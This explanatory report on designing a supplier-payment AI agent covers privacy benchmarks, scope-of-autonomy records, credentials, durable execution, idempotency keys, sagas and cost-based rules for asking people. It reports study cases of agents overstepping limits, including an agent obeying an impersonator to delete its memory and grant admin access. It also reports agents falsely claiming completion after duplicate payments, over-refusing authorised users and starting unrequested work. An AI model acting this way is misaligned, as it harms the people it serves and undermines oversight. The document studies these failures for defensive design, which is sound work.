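The supplier agent knows things that some of the parties must not learn, such as the highest price the manufacturer would pay. Marking facts as secret or public doesn't work well, because the same fact can be fine to share with one party but not another. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of how agents leak information in conversation, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, the supplier gives its account number so that finance can pay it. Passing the number to its bank for confirmation fits that purpose, but including it in a report to the purchasing manager doesn't.

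An agent may refuse to reveal a fact when asked for it directly but still disclose it as part of something larger. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent refused to hand over a Social Security number from an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. Another agent promised to reply only by email but then mentioned in a public chat channel that a secret existed. In the supplier run, the agent could make a similar mistake by forwarding the supplier a thread that still has the internal discussion of prices at the bottom.

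In a second test by Yang and colleagues, the model guards confidential data, such as salaries, in conversations of up to ten rounds. Some people may see the data and others try to get it by pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. A third test asks the model to arrange a meeting that suits everyone. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Keeping data from unauthorised people | Helping authorised people | Arranging a valid meeting |
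|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked data, but it also failed to help many people who had a right to it. A supplier agent that behaved like this would keep the bank details safe but also withhold them from finance. Newer models may score better, but the table shows why a company needs to look at both how often a model leaks data and how often it fails to help authorized people.

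Models also kept secrets less reliably as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had leaked something in 36% of conversations by the end. The supplier run includes many more than ten exchanges, so a short test before launch will probably overstate how well the agent keeps secrets.

The mix of people also affected privacy, improving it for some models and worsening it for others. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker and in none when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell three times as far with other people present. A company therefore has to test its own agent with its own mix of parties.

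The safest course is to keep a secret out of the agent's context. The manufacturer could have one agent negotiate with the supplier while a separate program checks each offer against the highest acceptable price and returns only "yes" or "no." The negotiating agent then can't reveal that price, although a supplier could estimate it by making enough offers.

Having one person speak for everybody may also help. In the meeting test, Yang and colleagues tried this with four models, which succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for all the participants, using their calendars. The supplier agent might likewise do better if the purchasing manager collected the departments' wishes on routine matters and passed them on. This would add to the manager's work, and finance should still approve payments itself.

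### Writing down the scope of autonomy

Even a principal with undisputed authority rarely wants the agent to do whatever it takes. OpenAI requires the model and the user to share a clear understanding of three things, which together make up the scope of autonomy:

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and how to trade them off;
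- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

Side effects also include sending emails, deleting files, gaining new permissions and handing work to sub-agents. Even within the scope, the agent should choose the least disruptive way to do the job, preferably one it can reverse.

The agent has to stay within the scope even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or the deployer can widen it. A broad scope invites surprises, but a very narrow one makes people confirm so many trivial steps that they start approving everything out of habit. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, and gives five example fields. For the supplier run, the record might look like this:

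| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Email, contract store, accounting system, payment system |
| `latest_time` | 6 p.m. on day 21 |
| `max_cost` | $500 for company-register searches and other fees; one payment to the supplier of up to $20,000 |
| `tool_constraints` | **Email:** only to the supplier, its bank and named staff. **Contract store:** save drafts and file the signed contract, but never sign. **Accounting system:** edit this supplier's record only; finance enters any change of bank details. **Payment system:** pay only after the bank has confirmed the account and finance has approved. |
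| `additional_details` | **Sub-goals:** collect the papers, agree the contract, open the account, make the first payment. **Pause if:** departments disagree, the supplier changes its bank details, or a term falls outside the purchasing manager's authority. **Confidential:** as in the table of parties. |

Software can enforce the spending limit and the list of email recipients, but the `additional_details` field is free text that the model has to read, remember and apply. Since agents lose and override instructions, the deployer should move anything important into the other fields. The record should also list who may change each line. For instance, the purchasing manager can extend the deadline, but only finance should raise the spending limit.

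The `latest_time` field is the shutdown timer, which OpenAI requires in every scope. Once it runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If the bank confirms the account on day 22, the agent may not make the payment that day without new permission. This is inconvenient, but it makes someone consider whether the arrangement still makes sense. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, found that permission for one purpose gradually spread to others in 44 of 695 cases. Without a timer, the access this agent needed for one supplier could still be open for the next.

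OpenAI lists creating sub-agents as a high-risk activity, along with hacking, deception, acquiring resources and self-modification. The agent may not do any of these without explicit authorisation. If the purchasing manager lets it use sub-agents, they must work under the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. They also need to share a single budget, because if a $500 limit were copied to each of four sub-agents, they could spend $2,000 in total.

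Sub-agents also rarely need all of the main agent's powers. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from an industry group, recommends delegating only the authority that the purpose requires. A sub-agent that reads registration papers, for example, needs access to those files but not to the payment system. *Delegation as Data* (2026) demonstrates one way to do this with Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The main agent records what each sub-agent may do, and a fixed set of rules checks every action against that record. The main agent can grant narrower powers as the work requires, but it can't change the rules.

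Where the check happens also matters. If the harness blocks the agent's payment tool until the bank has confirmed the account, an agent that can write and run programs might still write one that contacts the payment system directly, bypassing the harness's rule. Course slides from UT Austin warn of the same gap in software that enters students' grades. They distinguish between the harness's permissions, the operating system's limits on what a program can reach, and the application's own checks. The operating system can stop a program from connecting to the payment system, but only the application, here the payment system, can check whether a payment is correct. The payment system should therefore check for finance's approval itself, however the request arrives.

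The record must also be kept where only the deployer can edit it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider persuaded an agent to save a link to a set of rules that the outsider could rewrite at any time. The agent then shared the link with another agent without being asked.

### Proving who is speaking and for whom the agent acts

A table of parties is of little use if anyone can pose as one of them. A researcher working with Shapira and colleagues changed his display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that his account number didn't match and refused to accept him as the owner. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him. It then followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to give him administrator access.

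Writing the owner's account number into the agent's permanent instructions would have helped on Discord, but the number can't identify the owner in an email or a phone call. The manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by accepting important instructions only through systems where staff log in. An email that appears to come from the finance director can then prompt the agent to look in the accounting system, but it can't change the bank details. The agent has to check a suspicious message through a route that the sender doesn't control. Two other agents in the study correctly suspected that an email was fraudulent, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the sender claimed to have taken over.

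The supplier's bank and the payment system, in turn, must be able to verify for whom the agent acts. If the agent logs in with the purchasing manager's password, it gets all of the manager's powers, and the records attribute everything it does to the manager. It is better to give the agent its own credential, a small digital document signed by the manufacturer that names the company, the agent, the permitted actions, the spending limit and the expiry date. The payment system checks the signature and the limits, confirms that the company hasn't withdrawn the credential, and records which agent made the payment and on whose authority. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program use an account on another, already provides this kind of limited, expiring access. A system for agents must also show the whole chain of authority when one agent passes work to another.

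Companies that forbid staff to delegate to agents may have worse records as a result. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that people work around such bans, and that it is better to allow exceptions and log them. The log should show who authorised an agent's action, what powers that person granted, and when those powers ended.

Common rules for authorising agents are still being developed. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents, with identity and authorisation among its priorities. Even a perfect credential would prove only that the manufacturer gave the agent the power to pay. If a forged letter has put a false account number into the accounting system, a validly signed payment will still go to the wrong recipient.

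## Pausing, resuming and undoing work across several systems

Suppose the supplier agent sends the draft contract to the legal department on day 11 and gets an answer on day 14. If the program keeps running while it waits, a server restart or software upgrade could erase whatever it holds only in memory. Hosting services also shut down programs that seem to have frozen. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that on Amazon's AgentCore service, an agent that stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes.

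### Durable execution

The usual solution is durable execution, which keeps a run's progress in a database so that the run can continue after its program has stopped. For legal's approval, it works like this:

1. The harness logs every step. It writes down what it is about to do, does it, and then writes down the result.
2. When the agent needs legal's answer, the harness saves a checkpoint with the agent's place in the run, the question and the deadline for a reply.
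3. The program stops and releases the machine. From then on, waiting costs little more than the storage.
4. Legal's answer goes into the database and wakes the run. If the deadline passes first, that wakes it too.
5. The program replays its earlier steps. Wherever the log holds a result, the harness returns that result and doesn't repeat the action. The first step without a result is the first one that really runs.

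DBOS's *Reliable Human-in-the-Loop* describes a product that stores the deadline and the reply in the customer's database, so the wait survives restarts and upgrades. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a wait can last for months without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare also has a version for agents that write their own code, which records the action that needs approval and stops just before it. After approval, it reruns the same code, using stored results for the steps already completed.

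An ordinary program that is rerun with the same results will usually take the same path, but a model may write something slightly different each time. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint from just before a payment that had already gone through. In all ten trials, the agent paid again under a new reference number, so the simulated bank didn't recognise the duplicate. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. This was a small test with one model, but the researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. A harness can avoid the problem by logging the model's exact payment request and reusing it after a restore.

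### Paying only once

Even with the log, the agent can't always tell whether an action went through. Suppose that on day 21 the harness records that it is about to pay the supplier $20,000, sends the request, and loses the connection. The payment system may never have received the request, may have paid without its reply getting through, or may still be working on it. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. Trying again could bring the total paid to $40,000, while giving up could leave the supplier unpaid.

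An idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request, solves this. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness sends the key with the payment request, and the payment system stores it with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the system returns the original result without paying again, so the harness can safely resend the request until it gets an answer. The payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed, which would catch a retry with a different amount.

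*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models with and without such keys on six simulated services, including billing and email, whose requests failed in controlled ways. When an action had gone through but the reply was missing, the six strongest models looked it up before trying again and duplicated it in just 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, the same lookup found nothing, and these models caused duplicates in 56% of cases. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

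Waiting longer before checking helps only if somebody knows the longest a request can be delayed. Li proved that without such a limit, no amount of checking can guarantee that a payment is made only once. In one experiment with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a one-hour limit left duplicates in 16% of cases, and the average case took about 50 minutes. With keys available, 8% of cases had duplicates and the average case took about a minute.

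In the main comparison, offering a key for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without a key. Two agents changed the key when they retried, which defeats its purpose. When agents retried a delayed request with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The harness should therefore create the key and keep it for retries.

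Somebody also has to check the payment records, because 90% of the agents that had duplicated an action reported that the task was complete. Oddly, the strongest models caused fewer duplicates when a service gave them no way to look anything up (13% of cases) than when they could look things up but had no key (around 30%). When they couldn't look anything up, they usually asked a person.

With some designs, a key no longer identifies a repeated request after a long pause. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores keys for 24 hours by default, so after a three-day wait it would treat a repeated request as new. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key partly from the approximate time, so a key recalculated three days later would be different. For the supplier, the harness could build the key from the supplier's number, the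 invoice number and the words "first payment," none of which change during a pause. If the payment system may no longer have the key, the harness should first search for a payment against that invoice. This search is far more reliable after three days than after one minute, because a delayed request has almost certainly arrived by then.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Ensuring that a payment is made only once doesn't help if the company should not have paid at all, or if a later step fails and makes the earlier ones pointless. Within one database, a transaction handles such cases by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To do this, the database may lock the records involved until the transaction ends, which is fine if the lock lasts only a fraction of a second.

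*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction, which can last hours or days and hold up other users' work, into a series of short ones called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other work can run between steps. Each step *T* has a compensating action *C* that counteracts it. If a saga fails after its third step, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating actions run.

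Compensation doesn't put everything back as it was, because other people can act on a step before the saga ends. By the time the supplier run fails, for instance, a colleague may have found the new supplier in the accounting system and ordered parts.

Suppose the two companies sign the contract on day 15, and the supplier goes into the accounting system on day 16. On day 18 the bank replies that the account doesn't belong to the supplier. The agent can't pay without the bank's confirmation, so the money is safe for now. It should then pass the matter to finance before it undoes anything. If the supplier mistyped a digit, finance can enter the right number and the bank can check again, and cancelling the contract would do more harm than the typo. But the supplier may also be a fraud. If finance gets no good explanation and the purchasing manager calls the deal off, this is what the manufacturer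 can do:

| Already done | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal drafts and notes | Reverse: delete them, or mark them as withdrawn | Almost nothing |
| Supplier's record in the accounting system | Reverse: deactivate it | Any orders that colleagues have placed |
| Signed contract | Offset: legal ends it under one of its terms or negotiates a way out | Possible costs, and a supplier who knows the manufacturer's terms |
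| Email announcing the payment date | Offset: send a correction | The supplier has read the first email |
| Fees for company-register searches | None | The money is spent |

If the $20,000 had already gone out, the manufacturer could only ask for it back.

The agent should deactivate the accounting record before legal ends the contract. If legal ended the contract first, colleagues could keep ordering from a supplier with no contract. The agent may edit the record itself, but signing anything is outside its scope of autonomy, so its compensating action for the contract has to be asking legal to end it.

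*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this kind of recovery for agents. The software logs each action and pairs it with one that reverses it, such as cancelling a flight booking. If a step fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another way to do it. If neither works, it runs the reversing actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. In tests on complex problems, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both speed and the amount of text the model had to process than methods that leave recovery to a model.

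If the software can't find a compensating action for a step, it assumes the step had no side effects, which would be dangerous in the supplier run. The assumption works for a search, but a sent email has no "unsend" tool, so the recovery would skip it. If a compensating action fails, the software stops and reports the error, and a person has to finish the recovery. The deployer should therefore list every action in advance with its remedy, and write "ask legal" or "cannot be undone" where no tool exists. The harness also has to keep the details that a remedy will need. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system of this kind, stores each step's inputs, outputs and context so that it can compensate for the step much later.

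A different order of steps would have prevented most of the damage. The bank check needs only the account details, which the supplier sent on day 4, so the agent could have contacted the bank on day 5. It generally makes sense to do the checks that might fail first and leave the actions hardest to undo for last. Here, that means collecting the papers, checking the account, signing the contract, opening the accounting record and then paying. If the bank had replied on day 7, the manufacturer would have lost only some drafts and a search fee.

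This order has drawbacks too. The manufacturer will check some suppliers that never sign. A check from day 7 is also two weeks old when the payment is due, so the bank has to confirm the account again. If the bank refuses to answer before there is a contract, legal can write one that takes effect only once the account is confirmed.

### How current protocols represent a waiting task

Software outside the harness also has to track when a task is waiting. The supplier may have its own agent, and the contract store is a separate system. Two open standards cover these connections. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data.

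A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sorts its task states into groups:

| Group | States | What the requesting agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | Wait, or ask for the current state |
| Interrupted | Input required, authentication required | Supply what is missing |
| Ended | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | Start a new task if more work is needed |

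There is also a placeholder for an unspecified state. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks the supplier's agent for registration papers without specifying which country's tax form to include. The supplier's agent changes the task's state to "input required." The manufacturer's agent replies in a message with the same task ID, and the work continues.

By default, the requesting agent's call stays open until the task ends or is interrupted. Ghumare suspects this setting causes many timeouts. When the wait will last days, the agent should ask for an immediate reply and later either check the task's state or receive a notification. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, notifications may arrive twice, and an agent may, but need not, recognise repeated messages. A company that uses A2A therefore has to guard against duplicates itself.

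Under the July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool that needs more information now returns a result marked "input required" that contains its question. The agent's software gets the answer and repeats the original request with the answer attached. Neither side has to keep a session open while waiting for the answer. If the connection breaks during a request, the agent's software has to resend it under a new request ID, so the request ID can't also serve as an idempotency key.

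MCP calls such a question an elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) provides two ways to ask one, through a form or a link to a web page. Passwords and payment credentials must go through the web page, which keeps them away from the model. The person can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. If a lawyer closes the window by accident, the harness should ask again later rather than record a refusal or an approval.

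Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for longer jobs. The tool returns a task ID, which the agent's software uses to check on the task and send answers. The task's state can be working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. Each task can have a time limit, after which the tool may delete it. The specification's example uses one hour, which is too short for a lawyer who takes three days to reply. Cancelling is only a request, so the task may still finish, and the agent must check what happened before it starts any compensating action.

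Cloudflare expects an elicitation to take minutes and recommends durable execution for approvals that take longer. The manufacturer's harness should also use durable execution for the three-day wait for legal. It has to keep track of who may answer too, because "input required" doesn't show whether the answer should come from legal or the purchasing manager.

### What to recheck after a pause

Durable execution makes outdated facts a bigger problem, because a resumed run reuses its stored results, including the bank details from day 4. Rechecks therefore have to run as new steps rather than replay results from the log.

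| What may have changed | When to check | What to do if it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Before the contract goes for signature | The purchasing manager decides again |
| Contract wording | Just before signature, against the version legal approved | Legal approves the new wording |
| Bank details | Just before payment | Finance updates them and the bank confirms again |
| The agent's permissions | At every action, in the system that carries it out | The agent stops and asks for a new scope |
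| Staff | Before sending a question and when the answer arrives | The question goes to whoever now has the authority |
| Company rules, or the model behind the agent | When the run resumes | The purchasing manager reviews the remaining steps |

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that an agent should have only the powers that everyone in its chain of delegation currently holds. If the purchasing manager changes jobs on day 13 and loses the power to buy parts, the agent loses it too, even though its own settings haven't changed. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the proposed system can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, reduce the agent's powers, change the details of the action, postpone it or undo it. Tallam has tested the part that makes these decisions, but not a complete system with a live agent.

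### When an approval should lapse

An approval covers a particular text, amount or recipient, so the harness should store exactly what the person approved, along with their name, the time and an expiry date. If a supplier changes a clause after legal has approved a contract, that approval no longer applies, however small the change looks to the agent.

An approval for one payment should also lapse once the agent has used it. Restoring a checkpoint can bring a used approval back, because the restored agent has no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated approval service. The service accepted a used approval in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected every reuse when it kept its own list of used approvals. For the supplier run, that list belongs in the payment system, where restoring the agent can't change it.

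If the lawyer who approved the contract leaves on day 16, her approval can stand, since she had the authority when she gave it and the company has already acted on it. But if someone leaves after giving the agent a standing permission, such as permission to pay this supplier's routine invoices without asking each time, their successor should decide whether to renew it. AWS recommends limiting standing permissions to specific operations and making them easy to withdraw. For riskier operations, it recommends either refusing such permissions or having someone reconfirm them regularly.

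How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. Legal's approval could reasonably last as long as the supplier's offer, provided the wording stays the same. Finance's approval of the payment should probably last no more than a day or two, because a change of bank details could send the money to the wrong account. Short limits mean more repeat requests, but the agent can avoid some of them by asking the bank to confirm the account before asking finance to approve the payment. Finance then sees the latest details, and the agent can pay the same day.

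## Deciding when to stop and ask a person

Approvals protect the company, but each one takes somebody's time and usually delays the run. If the supplier agent asked about all 60 consequential steps, the purchasing manager might as well do the job alone, but an agent that never asked would eventually pay the wrong account. The company therefore needs a way to decide which steps the agent should ask about.

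### Comparing the costs

The basic method for deciding when to ask is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user, or made the appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Asking tended to be the best option when the probability was in the middle range, because a needless question is less annoying than a needless appointment but less helpful than making an appointment the user wanted.

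For a company's agent, it is easier to count losses in money. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *q* the chance that the person catches the error, and *C* the cost of asking, in both attention and delay. Acting without asking costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *C* plus the losses from errors that the person misses, which come to (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

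*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

This assumes that an error costs nothing more once someone catches it, and that the person never blocks a correct action.

Suppose the company also lets the agent pay the supplier's later invoices. An invoice for €40,000 is due, and an email has just arrived with new bank details. Assume that 3% of such changes are forged or mistaken, and that money sent to a wrong account can't be recovered. A finance clerk who calls the supplier on a number already on file catches 90% of the bad changes. Asking the clerk costs €75, made up of €15 for 15 minutes of the clerk's time and €60 for the interruption and a day's delay.

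Asking then saves €1,080 in expected losses (0.9 × 0.03 × €40,000), about 14 times what it costs. Asking would still be worthwhile if only 0.21% of changes, about one in 480, were bad. Even a clerk who caught 10% of the bad changes would save an expected €120, though most of the expected loss would remain.

If a mistaken reminder to the supplier to return a form does at most €20 of harm, the agent should send reminders without asking, because a €75 question can't save more than €20. With these figures, no action that risks less than about €83 justifies a separate €75 question.

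Horvitz's option of doing nothing matters as well. Suppose that leaving a genuine invoice unpaid costs the manufacturer €2,000 in late fees and goodwill. The expected cost of each option then depends on how likely the new bank details are to be bad:

| Chance that the details are bad | Pay without asking | Ask finance, then pay if approved | Hold the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **€40** | €79 | €1,998 |
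| 3% | €1,200 | **€195** | €1,940 |
| 50% | €20,000 | €2,075 | **€1,000** |

When the probability of fraud is above about 32%, holding the payment is cheapest, because the clerk would still approve one in ten of the bad changes. An agent that strongly suspects fraud should therefore hold the money and report what it has found rather than ask for permission to pay.

The agent can sometimes reduce these problems by doing only part of the task. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. Similarly, the supplier agent could prepare the payment and leave finance to release it, so that less work remains after the clerk's call.

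### Where the rule breaks down

The least reliable number in the formula is *p*. To be 95% confident from experience that fewer than 0.21% of bank changes are bad, the manufacturer would need to see about 1,440 of them without a single bad one. The agent's confidence is a poor substitute, since a good forgery makes the agent both wrong and confident. Where the possible loss is large, the company is safer setting one figure for all changes of bank details than letting the agent estimate the risk of each email. Horvitz also allowed designers or users to set the thresholds without calculating them.

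The formula also gives the wrong answer if *L* leaves out losses to other parties. If the agent sends the supplier's bank details to the wrong address, the manufacturer may only have to apologise, while the supplier may become a target for fraud. Counting the supplier's loss corrects this error, but the choice that is best on average can still be unfair. The manufacturer could save a little each time the agent doesn't ask, over thousands of cases, while one small supplier suffers a ruinous loss. For harm of that kind, the company should require the agent to ask, even when going ahead is better on average.

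The formula doesn't account for authority. If *p* is zero, it never recommends asking, but only finance may enter new bank details in the accounting system, so even an agent that is certain of the account number has to leave the entry to finance. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that people often specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way. A user may let an agent gather information but expect to make the important decisions personally. They also argue that an agent shouldn't gain autonomy at the expense of limits the user has chosen. A long record of correct account numbers would therefore not entitle the supplier agent to start entering them.

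### Fixed triggers and the model's judgment

A company can deal with many of these exceptions through fixed triggers, conditions under which the agent always stops, however confident it is. Four of them cover much of the supplier run:

- **Irreversible actions:** a payment, for example. The deployer can mark the relevant tools in advance. Taken literally, this trigger would also stop every reminder email, since nobody can unsend one, so it needs a minimum loss as well.
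- **Actions outside the scope of autonomy:** writing to someone who is not on the list of recipients. Software can check this against the scope record.
- **Spending over budget:** a company-register search that would take the total above $500. Software can check this too.
- **Parties in conflict:** finance asks for 60 days to pay and legal for 30. Software will rarely detect this unless both departments fill in the same field, so the model usually has to notice it in the text.

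Fixed triggers don't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability, and where software enforces them, nobody can persuade the agent to skip them. But nobody can anticipate every reason to ask. If the purchasing manager tells the agent to "get decent terms," no budget or list of recipients will show that the agent and the manager understand "decent" differently.

The model has to judge for itself when to stop and ask. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. It trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. It also acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

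The two approaches work best when the triggers set a minimum. The model may ask additional questions, but it may not skip one that a trigger requires. If it could, asking would again depend on the model's confidence, which the triggers are meant to guard against.

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which proposes a similar principle for training its models. *'People matter more than AI'*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the models must stop when a person tells them to and must never expand their work beyond what people have authorized. If a model can't finish a task without breaking the rules, it has to fail the task. Suppose it is 5 p.m. on day 21, the supplier agent's payment is due by 6 p.m., and the bank still hasn't confirmed the account. Under the draft, the agent has to miss the deadline, however sure it is that the account is right.

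This prevents a model from weighing a rule against the goal of finishing the job. It doesn't ensure that the model will recognise when an action goes beyond what people authorized, which is often harder. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft asked for comments on where the wording was too loose to evaluate and how the code should work with several agents. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. It planned a six-week consultation and a revised version towards the end of 2026, which would guide its models from 2027.

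### The dispute over "proceed without asking"

In July 2026 Milco, a user of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, objected in *Proceed Without Asking* to an instruction that discouraged the agent from stopping to ask. He was frustrated that the agent kept starting work he hadn't requested. When he looked into the reason, the agent showed him a paragraph from its standing instructions, which stated that the user was not watching and could not answer questions during the task. It continued: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The agent was to stop only for destructive actions or for real changes of scope that the user had to decide.

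Milco found the same text in the program file. The harness seems to add it only under some settings, because the agent on his work account denied having it. His main objection was that the premise was false, since he was watching and could have answered at any moment. He wrote a counter-instruction that told the agent so, and added that it doesn't have permission to take an action just because the action is reversible. He also told it to ask him about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer.

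The original instruction makes sense when the user really is away. Suppose the agent is considering reorganising a file. The user has a 20% chance of not wanting this, and undoing it would take an hour, worth €60. If the user would catch the mistake 90% of the time when asked, asking saves €10.80 on average. When the user has gone home, waiting for an answer could leave the agent idle until morning and cost perhaps €100, so it should go ahead. It should ask if the user is at the screen, because an answer may then cost only €1.

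Both instructions are therefore flawed because they decide in advance whether the agent should ask. Anthropic's is written as if nobody is available, while Milco's would lead the agent to ask constantly, because most technical decisions have more than one defensible answer. It would be better for the harness to report truthfully whether someone is available and how quickly that person usually replies. In the supplier run, the harness could get this from the staff's calendars, and the agent could ask about smaller matters while the purchasing manager is online.

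"Reversible" also needs a narrower meaning than in programming, where restoring an old version of a file takes seconds. On day 16, finance can correct wrong payment terms just as easily, but by day 40 colleagues may have placed several orders under those terms.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published study of how people and agents share these decisions. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers but doesn't show how one action led to the next. The study also uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Claude classified the data because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

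In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more limited tasks.

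The increase was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed along with better models. When its own staff used Claude, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible for programming, but turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

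Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks. And since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, some may simply have learned how to change the setting.

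The agent stopped itself more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic sorted 500,000 pauses by Claude and 500,000 interruptions by people into common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
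| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval. Nearly half were about a choice of approach or an unclear request, and a rule to stop before payments or deletions would not have caught those. People most often interrupted Claude to supply context it could have asked for, which suggests that it sometimes failed to ask when it should have. But the study can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments or whether its questions were necessary.

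Among customers' agents, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. The first two figures are probably too high, because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

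The data cover only one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real work. Anthropic uses the findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, and it sells agents that such laws would slow down. Its argument that people need to be able to step in at the right moment is still reasonable, but watching works best where mistakes show up before they do harm. A programmer can test code before releasing it, but the purchasing manager can't test a payment and won't be watching for most of the 21 days. The harness and the agent therefore have to trigger most of the stops in the supplier run.

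### Whether models ask when they should

If the agent has to start most of the stops, it matters whether models recognise when they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. The researchers created three to five gaps in each task by removing a fact, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. One database task asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without giving a time limit. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. The researchers chose gaps that an agent could almost never get past by guessing or searching.

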